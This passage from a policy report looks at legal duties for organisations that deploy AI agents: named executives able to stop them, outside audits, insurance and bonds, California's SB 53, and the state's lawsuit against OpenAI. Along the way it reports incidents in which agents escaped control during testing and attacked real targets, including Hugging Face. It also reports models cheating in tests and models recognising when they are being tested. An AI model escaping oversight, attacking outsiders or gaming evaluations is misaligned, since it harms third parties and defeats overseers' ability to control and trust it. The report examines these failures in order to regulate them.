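An agent can do a lot of damage while managers work out who is allowed to switch it off. In August 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market and lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Before trading opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses.

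Knight's software was much simpler than an AI agent, but the case shows that a named executive, or a deputy on every shift, must receive the warnings and know how to withdraw the agent's access to other systems. The organization must also be able to keep operating without the agent. If the hospital has dismissed its scheduling clerks, an order to stop the agent could leave patients with no way to book a scan.

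The pauses at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic show that an organization can stop a risky use once it knows about the problem. No 2026 study appears to have compared organizations that name a responsible executive with those that don't. Naming a junior manager who can't overrule the sales department would create another moral crumple zone, so the law should require someone senior enough to stop a risky use and accept the consequences.

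### Outside audit

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). California's complaint alleges that the company later admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the difference shows why the public should not have to rely on the failures a company chooses to disclose.

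METR's investigation established how many agents had communicated and how many took part in the attack. An ordinary deployer's auditor could do something similar on a smaller scale by checking a random sample of 200 of the agent's actions against the hospital's records.

An auditor sees only what the company provides, so an audit duty should include a right to the original logs. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. In 2026 the leading developers released new models every few months, and findings about one model might not apply to its replacement.

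### Proof of ability to pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a small company has assets of $2 million and uses an agent with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. A safeguard that costs $200,000 a year would halve the expected harm from $1 million to $500,000 a year. But the company can lose no more than $2 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss only from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, and the company would save money by leaving it out.

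Requiring the company to carry insurance can correct this, but only if the policy is large enough. With a $10 million policy, halving the risk would cut expected claims by $50,000, still much less than the safeguard costs. The policy would have to cover at least $40 million before the savings on the premium could pay for the safeguard. The insurer would also have to check that the safeguard was working, which insurers do not always do.

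Under American trucking law, most companies that haul ordinary freight between states must show they can pay at least $750,000 for an accident, while those carrying the most hazardous materials must show they can pay $5 million. A law for AI agents could similarly set a higher minimum for companies whose agents move money or control equipment than for those whose agents book appointments.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests that such rules can work. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring all producers to post a bond or other guarantee. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that environmental damage fell afterward and many of the smallest producers left the business, and both effects would matter for AI.

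The table lists each duty with the failure it addresses. Limits on models and access can prevent harm, while most of the other duties depend on someone noticing the harm.

| Duty | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model on independent results | Harmful shortcuts | Cheating in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests | Rankings change with the hazard, and models may recognize a test |
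| Narrow permissions and network access | Harm to outsiders, and actions that are hard to undo | The AI Security Institute tightened access after agents attacked real targets | Barriers can fail, and tight ones make the agent less useful |
| Records and detection | Harm that nobody notices | OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim | False alarms, and cheating that spreads after detection, as Vaid found |
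| Prompt incident reports | People who cannot protect themselves | The Medicare and Philadelphia cases came to light months late | A deployer cannot report what it has not found |
| A named executive able to stop the system | Delay while managers decide who is in charge | The institute and Anthropic paused risky uses, but no study compares organizations | Useless without timely warnings and real authority |
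| Outside audit | Incomplete accounts by the company | METR established the scale of the Hugging Face attack | Depends on access and goes out of date |
| Proof of ability to pay | Harm larger than the deployer's assets | None from 2026; damage fell after Texas required bonds from oil producers | May exclude small deployers and cannot cover a disaster |

### Laboratories as deployers

A laboratory that uses its own AI agents has both the developer's knowledge and the deployer's control, so it cannot claim that a supplier hid a flaw. But no customer can demand logs or refuse an unsafe version, and the model may be more capable than any on sale. The EU AI Act's deployer duties would not cover much of this activity, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

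California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use of AI models by the companies that train the largest ones. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal-use risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

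The law's incident reporting requirement is much narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

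New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. As amended, it follows California's law closely, so it should also cover internal use. But the shorter deadline won't help if an incident like the Hugging Face attack still falls below the threshold. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits would be most valuable if they examined both the models each laboratory sells and how it uses its own agents.

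*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's general approach of letting companies design their own safeguards while the state checks their claims. It argues that early rules could lock in policies that do not work, but recommends ensuring that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. The events of July support that recommendation, since a government cannot check a company's claims if it never learns of the most instructive failures.

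### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, without relying on SB 53. The complaint alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing practices are a public nuisance, meaning they unreasonably interfere with the rights of the community. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

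OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, the organizations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. The reply has some force, because Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also had incidents. But if the problem is common, laboratories can more easily foresee the harm. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

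California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 for each defendant. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the penalty.

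Public nuisance is an uncertain basis for such an order. California courts used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker. If California wins, laboratories there would in effect have a duty to contain the agents they test, owed to people who never agreed to the risk.

### Who controls an agent in a hospital

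The standoff between hospitals and the companies that build the most advanced AI models matters most where an agent's mistakes could seriously harm patients. Brian Anderson told Tanner that health systems are "deeply concerned" about such uses, and clinicians may not know why an agent made a decision.

The AMA says that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable for it. This is harder to apply to agents than to a sepsis alarm, because the hospital and the AI laboratory each control part of what an agent does. The hospital decides which records the agent may open and whether it may contact patients. The laboratory trains the model and, if it runs the model on its own computers, can change or withdraw it remotely.

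Dividing responsibility along the same lines would resolve much of the dispute. The hospital would be responsible for giving the scheduling agent power to remove patients, and the laboratory for an update that made the agent take more shortcuts. For this to work, the hospital would need notice of updates and its own copy of the logs. A laboratory that wanted the power to override a hospital's settings, for instance to stop an attack, would have to accept responsibility for using that power.

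### What must remain with developers

A deployer such as a hospital can restrict a model that misbehaves or stop using it, but usually only the developer can change its training. Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, since Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%.

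The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in a replay of the institute's July scenario, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. A hospital could not find out, because that would require access to the model's training and internal workings.

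This is a strong argument for developer duties, such as testing models before anyone uses them, telling customers about known failures and fixing them. Developers can also build logs and permission controls into their products, which would cost far less than having thousands of deployers build their own. Developer duties do little once an uncooperative or distant developer has released a model that anyone can download. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, so deployers who choose them take on more of the testing and control work themselves.

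Developers can be judgment-proof too. Even a laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not pay for the worst disasters its models might cause, and insurers are wary of losses that strike many customers at once. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when an accident could have been much worse. If a $10 million accident had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster, the court would add $100 million. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still could. But courts would struggle to estimate such odds, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

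Licensing is the better tool for losses too large for anyone to cover, because a regulator can refuse permission before the harm occurs. It would be excessive for an agent that books scans. A regulator that relied on tests before release could also get unreliable results, because some models recognize when they are being tested. A license that covered how a laboratory uses its own agents, with inspections while they work, would be harder to satisfy with good test results alone.

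### Small deployers

Heavy duties could mean that only large organizations can use AI agents. A hospital network can pay for an audit and keep someone on call to stop an agent, but a clinic with three doctors probably cannot. If the clinic goes without agents, its patients may wait longer for appointments, and larger competitors gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

Exempting small deployers would create a different problem. The company with $2 million in the earlier example has little reason to prevent a $100 million loss, and an exemption would remove the duties that might make it take more care. A small company's agent can also send as many messages or attack as many websites as a large company's, so the company's size does not limit the damage.

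It would be better to base exemptions on what the agent can do than on the size of the company. A clinic could reasonably skip the outside audit and the large insurance policy if its agent works inside one system and can only propose appointment times for a clerk to confirm. A company of any size would have to meet the full set of duties if its agent can spend money, change medical orders or browse the internet freely. A small company could still use a more powerful agent through a provider that kept the logs, monitored the agent and carried the insurance, as long as the contract made clear which of them could shut the agent down.
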